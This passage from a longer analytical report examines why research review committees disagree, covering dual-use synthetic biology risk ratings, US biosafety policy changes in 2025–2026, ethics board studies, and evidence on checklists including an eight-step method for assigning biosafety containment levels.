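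Greene and colleagues expected experts to vary less than students because experts share knowledge and experience. They found no sign of this (p = 0.51). With so few experts per project, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. But the students came from every inhabited continent except Australia, while all the experts came from the United States, Canada or Europe, and that alone might have made the students disagree more. The result gives little support to the idea that a laboratory can get consistent reviews just by hiring experienced reviewers.

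The students also rated each project's risk twice, once right after reading about it and again after answering the structured questions. Greene and colleagues thought the questions might change the students' minds, perhaps by showing them how little they knew about the harms and benefits. The average rating did not change (p = 0.83), either overall or for any single project.

The test compared average ratings, so it could not detect changes that cancelled out. Suppose four students first rate a project 1, 2, 4 and 5, then all rate it 3 after answering the questions. The average is 3 both times, even though the students disagreed widely at first and then agreed. Greene and colleagues report no test of whether the ratings moved closer together. The students may also have kept their second ratings close to the ones they had just given. The experts gave only one rating, so we don't know whether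 answering the questions would have changed it.

The experts disagreed this much even though they all used the same detailed form, adapted from official guidance. The form may have helped somewhat, but the study had no comparison group that worked without it.

### What a five-person committee could miss

Real dual-use reviewers work in groups, and Greene and colleagues used the individual answers to estimate what a group might overlook. Two of the eight experts who assessed Insect Vectors would have stopped it. If reviewers in general are like these eight, a randomly chosen reviewer has a probability of 1 − 2/8, or 75%, of being willing to let the project continue. For five independently chosen reviewers, the probability that all of them are willing is:

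(1 − 2/8)^5 = 0.75^5 = 0.237

About 24% of five-person committees would therefore contain nobody who wanted to stop Insect Vectors. For Psilocybin, which one expert in eight would have stopped, the figure is 51%:

(1 − 1/8)^5 = 0.875^5 = 0.513

(The journal's web page for *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* misprints these formulas with 12/8 and 11/8 in the brackets, which would make both probabilities greater than 1.)

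The same numbers show that whether any reviewer objects to a project could depend on where the researcher works. If two institutions each drew five reviewers from this pool, there would be a 36% chance that exactly one committee included someone who wanted to stop Insect Vectors, and a 50% chance for Psilocybin. Larger committees would miss such objections less often.

All of these figures rest on the opinions of eight people. A 95% confidence interval for two out of eight runs from about 3% to 65%. At the low end, 85% of committees would lack an objector, and at the high end, fewer than 1% would. Institutions also don't choose reviewers at random. They may look for different kinds of expertise or appoint five colleagues who think alike.

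One reviewer who wants to stop a project can still lose the argument to four who don't. If no one objects, discussion may make things worse, because groups that start in agreement tend to become more certain as they talk. Greene and colleagues note that this fits anecdotal reports of review entities approving nearly everything.

The calculation also leaves out any danger that the whole sample underestimated. No expert wanted to stop Immune Escape, and they gave it an average risk of only 1.60, but iGEM considers the project a near miss. The team had built in a kill switch to stop the fungus from spreading, but had not dealt with the possibility that someone would use its methods on other pathogens. In 2019, the year after the project, iGEM added policies on gain-of-function work, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The study has no independent measure of the project's risk,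 so it cannot show whether the experts agreed because of a shared bias or iGEM overreacted.

### From individual reviewers to committees

Greene and colleagues give three reasons why real reviews may be more consistent than their results suggest. Committees pool what their members know, and may include someone who knows how often such projects succeed or what a malicious group could do with one. Committees can also question the researchers, whereas several reviewers in the study complained that they had too little information. Finally, the four projects were borderline cases, because iGEM's rules exclude the most obviously dangerous work and the pilot survey had removed the obviously harmless projects. Including both kinds would have produced more agreement.

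If each committee only averaged five independent ratings, the spread between committees would be about 45% of the spread between individuals. Discussion might reduce the spread further, or increase it if each group moved toward a stronger version of its initial view. The study doesn't provide evidence for either effect, because the participants didn't discuss their ratings.

One simplification works in the other direction. Reviewers counted as endorsing a safeguard whether they answered "seriously consider" or thought the team should not continue without it. In a real review, that difference would matter a great deal to the researcher.

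Greene and colleagues write that very little research compares several reviewers' opinions of DURC risk across a fixed set of projects. They studied individual reviewers because organising and paying many groups would have been difficult. This evidence is therefore weaker than that on ethics boards and animal committees, where whole committees judged identical protocols. It is especially limited on the containment level, biosafety committees' most distinctive decision, because participants did not choose one.

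Committees may also differ on containment. NIH sorts pathogens into four risk groups by how dangerous they are, but the group numbers need not match the four containment levels. Work with a risk group 3 pathogen often takes place at level 3, but a committee may choose a higher or lower level depending on the procedures and any genetic changes. A committee that simply matches the level to the risk group will sometimes choose a different level from one that assesses each experiment separately.

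People who work in biosafety believe that practice varies. In March 2026, ABSA International (2026), their professional association, sent NIH its recommendations and anonymous comments from a survey of biosafety professionals. In a comment that received nine likes, one respondent complained of "*wildly* different interpretations of laboratory safety" across states and types of institution. Another proposed an online tool that would work out a mandatory minimum level from an agent's properties, so that scientists and managers could no longer negotiate over it.

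*Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper that draws on surveys, interviews and workshops, similarly calls US implementation fragmented, uneven and highly dependent on each institution's resources and expertise. These informed opinions do not show how often two committees would reach different decisions about the same experiment, since a poorly funded committee might be slower than a well-funded one without being more lenient.

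### Why inconsistency is hard to see from outside

Each biosafety committee normally reviews only its own institution's research, so an outsider has to compare different committees' decisions on similar projects. Differences in the containment they require might reflect the building, the equipment or the staff's experience.

Until recently, outsiders had little to compare. A new NIH rule requires institutions to publish approved minutes of biosafety committee meetings held from June 2025 onwards (University of Maine, 2025), but institutions can still redact them. Rebecca Moritz, the biosafety director at Colorado State University, told Salon in *The worrying murkiness of institutional biosafety committees* that she favoured openness as long as it did not endanger security, intellectual property or individual researchers. She said some other institutions were much more averse to the risk.

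Institutions may have a good reason to be cautious about releasing committee minutes. To explain exactly why a method is dangerous, a committee may have to describe how to misuse it, so the minutes most useful to an auditor are often the ones an institution has the best reason to withhold.

### The US rules in late 2026

The dual-use rules that applied when Greene and colleagues collected their data are no longer in force. In 2024 the government combined its policies on DURC and on enhanced pandemic pathogens into one, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, the White House issued an executive order directing its science office to revise or replace the new policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping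 High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came more than a year later and is dated July 20, 2026.

Under this policy, federal agencies cannot fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research falls into this category if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. A single new federal body must review any research that might meet this definition before it can receive federal money.

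The researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal meets or might meet the definition. If it might, the researcher and the institution's review entity analyse the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, they then prepare a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The federal body uses these documents to make its recommendation, ideally within 90 days.

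Having one federal body should make reviews more consistent for the projects that reach it. But a project gets there only if the researcher, the institution or the funding agency recognises that it might be dangerous. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), that judgment now depends less on a limited list of regulated pathogens and more on the potential consequences of the research.

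People can usually agree on whether a pathogen is on a list, but they may disagree about whether an experiment could have serious consequences for society. For example, Immune Escape fell outside the old lists, but it aimed to make a fungus deadlier, which arguably matches the first of the seven outcomes. If a federally funded laboratory proposed it today, the classification would depend on whether reviewers thought a better cockroach-killing fungus could do significant harm to society. The policy counts an outcome as potential if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but experts whose estimates of DURC potential range from 3% to 100% may apply that phrase very differently.

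Some supporters of tighter rules also feared that the vague wording would make the rules less clear, according to a news report excerpted in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a headline digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

Each year the federal body may randomly audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers declared that their work was not a concern, though the policy does not require it to. These audits can find hazards that the first reviewers overlooked, which checking only flagged projects would never reveal. Researchers and institutions that fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, which may encourage them to flag too much.

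The policy gave agencies until October 18, 2026 to set up the federal body and until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to establish their review entities. Federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research stays suspended under the executive order until the guidance and the review bodies are in place. The ban does not cover purely computational research, including AI models that design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern.

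Biosafety committees are at an earlier stage of change. In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy that would take effect six months after the final version is released. The comment period ended on October 19, so the existing guidelines will remain in force until at least April 2027.

The draft could make review more consistent in some ways and less consistent in others. NIH would set the minimum containment for new agents without an established level, and would publish its decisions when it allowed work with the more dangerous pathogens at a lower level than usual. Committees would have these precedents to follow. But the draft would also let single members approve lower-risk work, including research with unmodified pathogens in risk group 2, so decisions would depend more on who reviewed the project. A member could still refer a difficult case to the full committee.

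NIH also proposes a national centre to analyse anonymised reports of laboratory incidents and near misses. Institutions could report near misses voluntarily, and NIH would not use the reports against them unless someone was infected or an agent escaped into the environment. If enough institutions took part and described the containment they used, the reports could show where committees set containment too low.

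## Why reviewers disagree and when that is a fault

Accident reports might eventually show which committees were wrong, but not why competent committees disagree. In 2012 a blogger for Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center discussed hospital trials in which local boards had made conflicting demands, and knew of no literature that explained the root cause. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who observed board meetings or interviewed members. They could identify likely causes but not measure how much disagreement each one produces. Separating the causes is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

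### Missing information

Reviewers who know different facts can reach different decisions even if they share the same standards. Klitzman (2011), in *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of ethics boards at 34 US institutions. One described a parenting-skills study meant to help young mothers who had no family around to teach them. The researchers planned to run it at a private hospital that accepted only paying patients, so the mothers who needed it most would not have been there. The board spotted the problem because its members knew the hospital, and it urged the researchers to advertise in other clinics too. The protocol itself looked fine, so a board in another state would probably have missed the problem.

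Reviewers who lack information may also judge researchers by indirect clues. Laura Stark, a sociologist who observed three US ethics boards for a year, told Inside Higher Ed that members treated spelling mistakes as evidence of whether a researcher was careful enough to trust with details such as dosages. This may be why so many of the English committees commented on typos. Spelling is a poor substitute for knowing the researcher's record, which one of Klitzman's interviewees considered the most important thing after the proposal itself.

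When reviewers disagree because they have different information, the remedy is to give them all the same facts and let them question the researchers. This will help only if the missing facts would have affected the decision, and a survey of board members suggests which facts affect decisions.

### The vignette survey

*Uncertainty about effects is a key factor influencing institutional review boards' approval* (Wao, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2014) reports a factorial experiment in which review board members read short descriptions (vignettes) of invented clinical studies, rated how likely they were to approve each one, and explained why. The researchers randomly varied seven features of the studies, such as the seriousness of the disease and whether patients had to stop their standard treatment. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one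 separately.

Uncertainty about the treatment's benefits and harms was among the most common themes in the explanations, which came from 208 members at 42 institutions. Wao and colleagues then compared the members most inclined to approve with those least inclined, and found that uncertainty was associated with the decision. The odds ratio was 3.5 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.8), where 1 would mean no association. But this calculation treated several answers from the same person as if they came from different people. After correcting for that, the odds ratio was 8.9 with an interval from 0.93 to 85.4, which includes 1 and so does not rule out there being no association.

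The ratings give firmer evidence than the explanations, since people don't always know what influenced them. Mhaskar, Miladinovic and colleagues (2016), in *When are clinical trials beneficial for study patients and future patients?*, analysed the ratings and found that members were more likely to approve a trial when its effects were more uncertain. This makes sense because a trial usually gives different patients different treatments, and if doctors already know which is better, some patients get the worse one for no good reason.

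| Feature of the invented study | Odds ratio for approval | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients can continue standard treatment | 3.84 | 2.70 to 5.55 |
| Disease is life-threatening | 2.04 | 1.47 to 2.86 |
| Greater uncertainty about effects | 1.13 | 1.08 to 1.19 |

The odds ratio of 1.13 is not directly comparable with the other two figures, because uncertainty ranged from 1% to 100% in the vignettes and the article doesn't say how large an increase in uncertainty the ratio refers to.

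These results suggest one way that vague protocols could cause disagreement. If a protocol doesn't state the level of uncertainty, two members who would have responded identically to a stated level might guess different levels and vote differently. Members may also infer the level of uncertainty from the design. Dibao-Dina, Caille and Giraudeau (2018), in *Heterogeneous perception of the ethical legitimacy of unbalanced randomization*, surveyed board members worldwide about trials that assign more patients to one treatment than to the other. Members differed on whether this was ethical, and some people may take the uneven split as a sign that the researchers already favour one treatment. Wao and colleagues recommend that protocols report benefits and harms in a more standard way.

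The survey shows what influences members on average, but not why boards differ, because a feature could strongly affect every member without causing disagreement. Mhaskar and colleagues planned to calculate how much of the variation came from clustering (presumably, from which member was answering), but the article does not report the result. They found no significant link between approval and a member's age, education or years on the board. They also told members to assume that each study was scientifically sound and not to criticise missing details, which removed two common reasons for disagreement in real reviews.

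### Different readings of the same rule

Boards can have the same facts and still disagree about what a rule requires. Stark asked 18 boards how they would handle a hypothetical study testing whether employers' treatment of ex-convicts depended on race, and got very different answers. One chair complained to Klitzman that the US regulations leave too much to interpretation, such as what counts as a slight increase over minimal risk in research on children. The old dispute over whether boards should judge scientific design also continues. In *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*, Kusterbeck (2025) describes how Michael Wilkes and colleagues examined boards' written procedures to see how well the boards were meeting their obligation to judge it.

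Some of these differences are mistakes. Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* counts ignorance of the regulations among the harmful sources of variation. Training can correct that, but it helps less when the rule itself is ambiguous, because two trainers could teach different defensible readings. Someone with authority then has to choose one. Relias Media's *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions* describes a policy committee at Ohio State University that decides how the university's boards will approach various issues and takes up widespread inconsistencies when staff notice them.

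### Different tolerance of risk

Some disagreements would remain even if reviewers had perfect information and a perfectly clear rule. In *Should research ethics committees be told how to think?* (2007), G. M. Sayers, who chaired the Harrow ethics committee in London, describes a proposal that carried a very small risk of death for healthy volunteers. The committee refused it, but not unanimously. Sayers later sorted the members into protectionists, who wanted to prevent harm to volunteers; expeditors, who would tolerate more risk for the sake of research if volunteers understood it; and people who felt torn or abstained.

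It is hard to tell from verdicts alone when reviewers disagree about how likely harm is. Suppose two reviewers assess a program that finds ways around chatbots' safeguards. Reviewer A puts the chance that publication leads to serious harm at 2%, and reviewer B puts it at 20%. Both would accept a risk of up to 10%, so A approves and B refuses. Evidence about how quickly developers can fix the weaknesses it finds might bring their estimates close enough for them to agree.

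Now suppose both put the chance at 10%, but A would accept up to 20% and B only 5%. A would still approve and B would still reject. Better evidence would settle the dispute only if it moved their shared estimate below 5% or above 20%. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Real disputes usually involve both. In the dual-use rating study, perceived risk explained only part of the variation in the safeguards reviewers wanted. In the trial on premature babies, two English committees still refused approval after the researchers had defended opt-out consent in writing.

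Barke (2005), in *Balancing Uncertain Risks and Benefits in Human Subjects Research*, argues that US boards handle uncertain risks with a version of the precautionary principle, broadly leaning towards protection when the danger is unclear. This is compatible with the vignette survey, where uncertainty made approval more likely. Reviewers have a reason to approve a trial when they doubt which treatment is better, but a reason to hold back when they are unsure how badly it could hurt people. Two careful reviewers could therefore react in opposite ways to a form that asks only how uncertain the effects are.

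### Local precedent

At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, Stark said that earlier surveys tended to blame inconsistency between boards on uneven resources, such as staff, time and training. Stark thought boards also disagreed because each relied on its own past decisions. The members Stark observed compared a new protocol with cases their board had already decided, and rarely applied broad rules such as the Common Rule.

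Stark accepts the use of precedents in general, but they cause trouble when a board applies one from its own site to a study that runs at many, or judges a new method by an old case that only looks similar. Turnover matters too, because boards rely mostly on members' memories of precedents. Boards whose members stay for years tend to become rigid and look for a narrower set of problems, while boards with high turnover forget past decisions and contradict them.

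Klitzman's interviews support this. Several boards seemed more cautious because, in the previous 10 to 15 years, federal auditors had investigated their institution or members had feared they would. Boards were also reluctant to adopt each other's conclusions. One administrator said that when a board was told how another had resolved an issue, it would politely insist on working it out for itself.

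More money would not necessarily help, since a well-staffed board can apply its own precedents thoroughly. Stark suggests that boards share their precedents. Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto built a bank of past decisions for its own use, and the University of Otago in New Zealand hosts a public one. A shared archive could also spread a bad precedent, however. Stark also suggests assigning reviewers from the researcher's own field, who are less likely to choose the wrong comparison, though office politics could then influence decisions.

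### The course of the discussion

The same committee might also have decided differently on another day. In *The Curious Case of IRB Voting*, Stark (2012) describes members who typically began a meeting with serious disagreements and ended it with a unanimous vote. The strongest dissent Stark saw was an abstention.

Board members persuaded each other by citing facts, such as the failure rate in a recent article, personal experience, such as a father who would not understand a consent form, or professional experience, such as how participants had reacted in their own research. Professional experience tended to be the most persuasive. A board's decision may therefore depend on which member happens to have relevant professional experience. If that member is absent, the board may agree just as firmly on a different decision.

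Stark believes that members come to agree rather than just give in. That is reassuring, but it doesn't make the result more repeatable. Klitzman also traced differences between boards partly to the personalities of chairs and vocal members. Stark's evidence comes from only three boards, all unusually willing to let an outsider watch, so a more guarded board might behave differently.

This cause is especially hard to spot afterwards. In *Behind Closed Doors* (2011), Stark compares boards' discussions with the documents they produced and finds that the documents present the board as a single actor. Comparing minutes, as the English exercises did, therefore shows what committees decided but not how close they came to deciding otherwise. To find that out, a chair has to collect each member's opinion before the discussion starts.

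### Should boards agree at all?

The basic argument for consistency is that similar cases should be treated alike. If patients at one hospital get a protection that patients at another do not, there should be a better reason than that different boards reviewed the research. The same applies when one board refuses a researcher's study that another would have approved.

Moore and Donnelly (2018), in *The job of 'ethics committees'*, argue that boards should check whether proposals follow an established code instead of judging whether they are ethically acceptable. A proposal could pass one test and fail the other. They defend the code on grounds of practicality, publicity (researchers can read it in advance) and the separation of powers (the people who judge a proposal do not also set the standard). Boards that apply the same code should also agree more often, at least where it is precise.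 A code that requires risks to be "reasonable" would not help the Harrow committee. Schaefer (2018), in *Code-consistent ethics review*, defends a hybrid of code checking and ethical judgment.

Sayers summarises three arguments that Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin made in 2004 for why inconsistent decisions need not be a fault. Populations differ, so justice may require different decisions in different places. Reasonable people hold values that cannot be ranked on a common scale, so they may weigh the same risks and benefits differently without anyone being mistaken. And a fair process may be what matters morally, rather than matching outcomes. McGuinness, in *Research ethics committees*, likewise holds that inconsistent outcomes need not signal failure and that procedural fairness is of the utmost importance.

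Sayers also worries about who would have the power to decide what the consistent answer was. If it were a state office with an interest in promoting research, committees would no longer give independent opinions.

In *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019) describe a dilemma for anyone who must regularly make complex moral decisions. An algorithm ensures consistency but leaves out many morally relevant factors, which discretion can take into account only by letting decisions vary. In criminal courts, for example, a fixed sentence for theft treats someone who stole food for a hungry child the same as any other thief. Friesen and colleagues choose discretion, with safeguards to improve consistency.

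The argument from local populations is the weakest of these, at least for the United States. Although all of Klitzman's interviewees favoured local review, none gave a clear example of a community whose values called for a different decision. A rural committee chair said that local people were harder to recruit for invasive studies, but attributed this to unfamiliarity with research and, in some cases, a three-hour drive.

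The argument from reasonable disagreement is much better, but it covers only disputes about values. Sayers accepts this limit and leaves other inconsistencies to standard procedures. The argument cannot excuse a board that misread the regulations or never learned that the hospital turned poor patients away. Discretion is valuable because it lets reviewers respond to the details of a study, but that does not justify decisions that vary with which committee receives it. Friesen and colleagues could fairly reply that nobody has found a way to get this responsiveness without some of that variation. That makes the variation worth accepting, up to a point, and gives committees a reason to measure it.

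### When the harm would fall far away

Most of this debate concerns studies whose risks fall on the participants. Klitzman's interviewees defended local boards, saying that the boards know the participants and feel responsible for them. One chair argued that the farther a committee is from the participants, the harder it is to judge the risks and benefits.

Local knowledge is an argument against local review when the research is dual-use. If a laboratory publishes a way to make a virus spread more easily, the victims could live on any continent, and the local committee knows no more about them than any other committee. Its members do know the researcher, who may be a friend. Approval would benefit people the members feel responsible for and place most of the risk on strangers.

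A patient who thinks an ethics board was too lenient can decline to join the trial, but nobody asks the public for consent before a journal publishes a dangerous method. Biosafety committees have community members, but those members represent only the people around the laboratory.

Reasonable disagreement about risk causes a different problem here as well. When each hospital sets its own limit for its own patients, a lenient limit affects only those patients. Once a method is public, everyone lives with the limit of the most lenient committee that reviewed it. Suppose ten institutions could each carry out and publish the same experiment, which ought not to go ahead, and each committee independently has a 10% chance of approving it. The probability that at least one approves is:

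1 − (1 − 0.10)^10 = 1 − 0.349 = 0.651

So committees that are each right nine times out of ten would let the experiment through about 65% of the time.

The shared limit need not be strict, because the benefits of research reach distant people too. A committee that blocks a useful vaccine study harms patients it will never meet. But wrongly refusing a study is easier to undo than wrongly approving one, since another institution can often take up the refused work, while nobody can recall a published method.

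Reviewers can share a limit and still use discretion, which they need to recognise dangers that the rule-makers didn't foresee. A committee that only checked the government's old lists would not have flagged the cockroach-killing fungus.

Local knowledge remains useful for judging the facts. A committee that knows the building and staff can better estimate the chance of an accident. It may rightly demand more precautions from a badly run laboratory than from a good one doing the same experiment, because the risks differ. An AI company's own reviewers may know best how easily someone could strip the safeguards from its model. That knowledge helps them estimate the risk of releasing it, but gives them no special standing to decide how much of that risk the public should accept.

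## What checklists and structured forms have achieved

Reviewers who have the same facts and accept the same limit on risk can still forget to ask an important question. The usual remedy is a structured form, such as a checklist, template or scoring sheet, on which every reviewer answers the same questions. MRCT Center's *Research Ethics Review* (2025) is an optional guide that boards can use to supplement their discussion of a clinical trial. Its sections roughly follow the trial's protocol, from the study team and the scientific question to consent, data management and closing the trial. Other forms are compulsory, such as those in Brigham Young University's *Checklists Worksheets*, which members of the university's board complete as they review a study.

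A form might make reviewers cover every required topic, make them agree with one another, or prevent harm, and it can do one of these without the others. Two committees can answer every question on a form and disagree about most of the answers. They can also agree on every answer and still approve a dangerous experiment because none of the questions covered the danger.

The evidence that checklists and forms help is strongest for coverage, although the only good measurement comes from surgery. There is very little evidence that forms make reviewers agree. The evidence that checklists reduce harm is mixed. A surgical checklist seemed to prevent many deaths in its first large study, but checklists had no detectable effect when hospitals across a Canadian province adopted them.

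### Covering the required topics

The Common Rule already gives US ethics boards a list of criteria they must consider before approving a study. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, checked whether boards discussed these criteria. They recorded 20 meetings at ten leading academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009. For each application, they identified the criteria that were relevant to the study but not adequately addressed on paper, then searched the meeting transcript for any discussion of them.

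| Criterion | Reviews where the board needed to discuss it | Reviews where it did not | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 | 60% |
| Risks compared with benefits | 91 | 52 | 57% |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 | 54% |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 | 25% |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 | 21% |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 | 13% |
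| Informed consent | 104 | 2 | 2% |

The boards rarely overlooked consent, and they questioned it or asked for changes in 88% of reviews. But when an application had not properly compared the risks with the benefits, the board usually didn't either. Apart from consent, boards missed 152 of the 391 points that needed discussion, or 39%.

A member who said nothing about an issue in the meeting may have weighed the risks beforehand and found nothing worth raising. But Lidz and colleagues counted only points that the application had left open, so that member would have had to settle the point without asking anyone. Boards in general probably do worse than this sample, since these were leading institutions and about half of the boards that the researchers approached declined to take part.

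Lidz was nevertheless impressed by the discussions. "They just sometimes don't cover everything," he said in *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*. He suggested that staff could check privacy protections against a carefully designed checklist, which would give the board more time for safety and risk. This seems a sensible division of labour, since staff can look up whether an application explains how the researchers will store their data, but deciding whether a risk is worth taking requires judgement.

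Asking boards what they cover is a poor substitute for recording their meetings. *Institutional review boards in Saudi Arabia* reports a survey of 26 boards, in which 88% said they assess whether risks are reasonable in relation to benefits and only 35% said they assess how researchers protect confidential data. The American boards would probably also have said that they weigh risks against benefits.

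England's Health Research Authority has gone further than a list of criteria, with templates that organise both the review and the minutes under ten headings, including scientific value, recruitment, risk and benefit, consent, and the suitability of the researchers. Trace and Kolstoe found that the content in the minutes of the sleep box exercise was seldom under the most appropriate headings. Chairs may have let the discussion follow concerns as they came up, and some concerns belonged under several headings. Some managers who take the minutes also dislike the templates, and would rather record a meeting in the order it happened than rearrange it afterwards.

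The template therefore seems to have organised the paperwork more than the discussion. It may still have reminded committees of topics they would otherwise have missed, but Trace and Kolstoe analysed no minutes from before the template's introduction, so their study can't show whether it did.

The evidence from boards that have adopted checklists is mostly testimony. In Relias Media's *Streamlining protocol review with checklists*, DiMario, who helped develop one board's forms, expected to dislike them but says they made reviews deeper and better. According to *IRB overhauls its minutes template saving time and reducing words*, another board's redesigned template cut the average length of its minutes by 20%, to 2,000 words, and saved staff time. Neither board reports measuring whether members discussed more of the issues they should.

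Surgery has better data. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports how often patients at eight hospitals received six basic safety steps, such as antibiotics on time and a sponge count afterwards, before and after the hospitals introduced a checklist. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, a large improvement, though more than four in ten still missed at least one step.

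### Agreeing with one another

Committees and reviewers who use the same form can still disagree substantially, as the English committees and the dual-use experts did. Neither study shows how much they would have disagreed without a shared form.

Numerical scores alone don't make reviews consistent. Some animal committees weigh an experiment's expected benefits against its harm to the animals, and Varga cites a workshop where participants scored both. Their scores varied widely, as did their views on how far a less distressing technique could reduce the harm. Each reviewer decides what a benefit of "4 out of 5" means unless the form defines it. Such detailed criteria may be why the committees in Plous and Herzog's study agreed about pain.

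A better test would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without a form. Kumar, Kosambiya and colleagues (2015) presented a small trial of this kind in *A checklist approach to evaluation of scientific study protocol approvals removes bottleneck*. Two members of a scientific review committee assessed each of 28 protocols. One followed the usual procedure, and the other also used a checklist that medical journals recommend for the type of study.

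Reviewers with the checklist disapproved about a third fewer protocols (relative risk 0.67, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.03). The interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues describe the checklist as removing a bottleneck. But even if the difference is real, it would be an improvement only if the disapprovals it prevented were mistakes, and some of them may have been justified.

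Agreement within pairs of reviewers was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.39). Because each pair had one reviewer with a checklist and one without, this result doesn't show whether checklists improve agreement. Testing that would have required some pairs in which both reviewers used a checklist and some in which neither did.

### An eight-step method for biosafety levels

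Cena-Diez (2026), in *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment*, sets out a method for choosing containment levels, with a free online tool much like the one that a biosafety professional had proposed to NIH. The idea is that containment should depend on what people do with a microbe as well as on which microbe it is. The steps are:

1. Look up the agent's risk group, from 1 (least dangerous) to 4.
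2. List every procedure, with its volume, its concentration and how much aerosol (fine airborne droplets) it creates.
3. Rate the likely exposure as low, moderate or high. The worst of the three measurements decides the rating for each procedure, and the worst procedure decides it for the project.
4. Check nine factors that affect exposure, such as whether the operator has less than six months' experience. If two or more are unfavourable, consider stricter containment.
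5. Combine the exposure with the danger of the agent to get an overall level of risk.
6. Read the containment level from a table.
7. Choose the equipment, protective clothing and working rules for that level.
8. Write up the assessment, send it to the biosafety committee and set a date within 12 months to review it.

Cena-Diez estimates that all this takes three to six hours. The table in step 6 works as follows:

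| Agent | Low exposure | Moderate exposure | High exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk group 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2, for the risky step only |
| Risk group 2 | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Risk group 3 | Level 2+ under strict conditions, otherwise 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Risk group 3, but weakened | Level 2+ | Level 2+ or 3 | Level 3 |
| Risk group 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |

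Level 2+ is not an official level. It means a level 2 laboratory with extra precautions, such as double gloves and respirators.

Cena-Diez applied the method to six cases, two of which compare different ways of working:

| Case | Risk group | Exposure | Level assigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making a concentrated, disabled virus derived from HIV | 2 | High | 2+ |
| Growing tuberculosis bacteria for diagnosis | 3 | Low | 2+ |
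| Mass-producing a virus for gene therapy | 2 | High | 2+ |
| Breaking open *E. coli* with ultrasound | 1 | High | 1, with level 2 practices for the ultrasound step |
| HIV: routine infection of cells | 3 | Moderate | 2+ |
| HIV: concentrating the virus in a centrifuge | 3 | High | 3 |
| Gene editing with a viral carrier | 2 | High | 2+ |
| Gene editing with an electric pulse | 1 | Low | 1 |

The HIV case is a good argument for the method. Concentrating large amounts of the virus in a centrifuge is more dangerous than adding a little of it to cells, but a rule based only on the risk group would treat them the same. AI reviewers face a similar problem, since a model that is harmless in a sealed test may be dangerous with internet access.

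However, the cases do not show that the method is reproducible. The method was built from the recommendations of the World Health Organization and the main US manual, so it is unsurprising that all six results match them. Cena-Diez counts this match as evidence of validity. The cases were also mostly clear-cut.

Two of the worked examples break the written rules. For tuberculosis, Cena-Diez lists two unfavourable factors (daily work and a hardy microbe) but counts only one, and so does not apply the rule about considering stricter containment. The instructions for step 6 also allow level 2+ only for weakened agents, and these bacteria are not weakened, but a note to the table allows it for any risk group 3 agent under four conditions. A reviewer would therefore choose level 3 under the instructions but could choose 2+ under the note.

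For routine work with HIV, the table gives level 3 for a risk group 3 agent with moderate exposure, but Cena-Diez assigns 2+ because the virus does not spread through the air. The lower level agrees with existing guidance and may well be safe. The case describes the virus as wild-type and places it in ordinary risk group 3, though one could argue that it belongs in the "weakened" row, whose definition mentions agents that don't spread through the air. If the method's own author departs from the table, two committees using it could easily choose different levels.

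Cena-Diez plans a proper test of the method, in which at least ten biosafety professionals from at least three institutions would assess 10 to 15 scenarios, including at least two deliberately ambiguous ones. The method would pass with a kappa of 0.60 or higher. The test had not yet been run when the article appeared in July 2026.

The test would be worth running, but a pass would not show that the method improved agreement or that the levels were right. Every participant would use the method, and experienced professionals might have reached a kappa of 0.60 without it. Cena-Diez calls the volume and concentration thresholds rules of thumb that still need testing against measured exposure. If a threshold is too lenient, the method will replace random disagreement with consistent underestimates of the hazard.

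### Preventing harm

There is no good measurement of whether forms prevent harm in research review. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) examined 198 articles on ethics review and reported no established consensus even on how to evaluate the review itself.

Journal peer review provides a little evidence about whether checklists improve results. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, combined two studies in which some reviewers used a checklist of what a good article should report. Across 152 manuscripts, the final versions were 0.19 standard deviations better when reviewers used the checklist, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.22 to 0.61, so the checklist may have helped moderately, done nothing or made the articles slightly worse.

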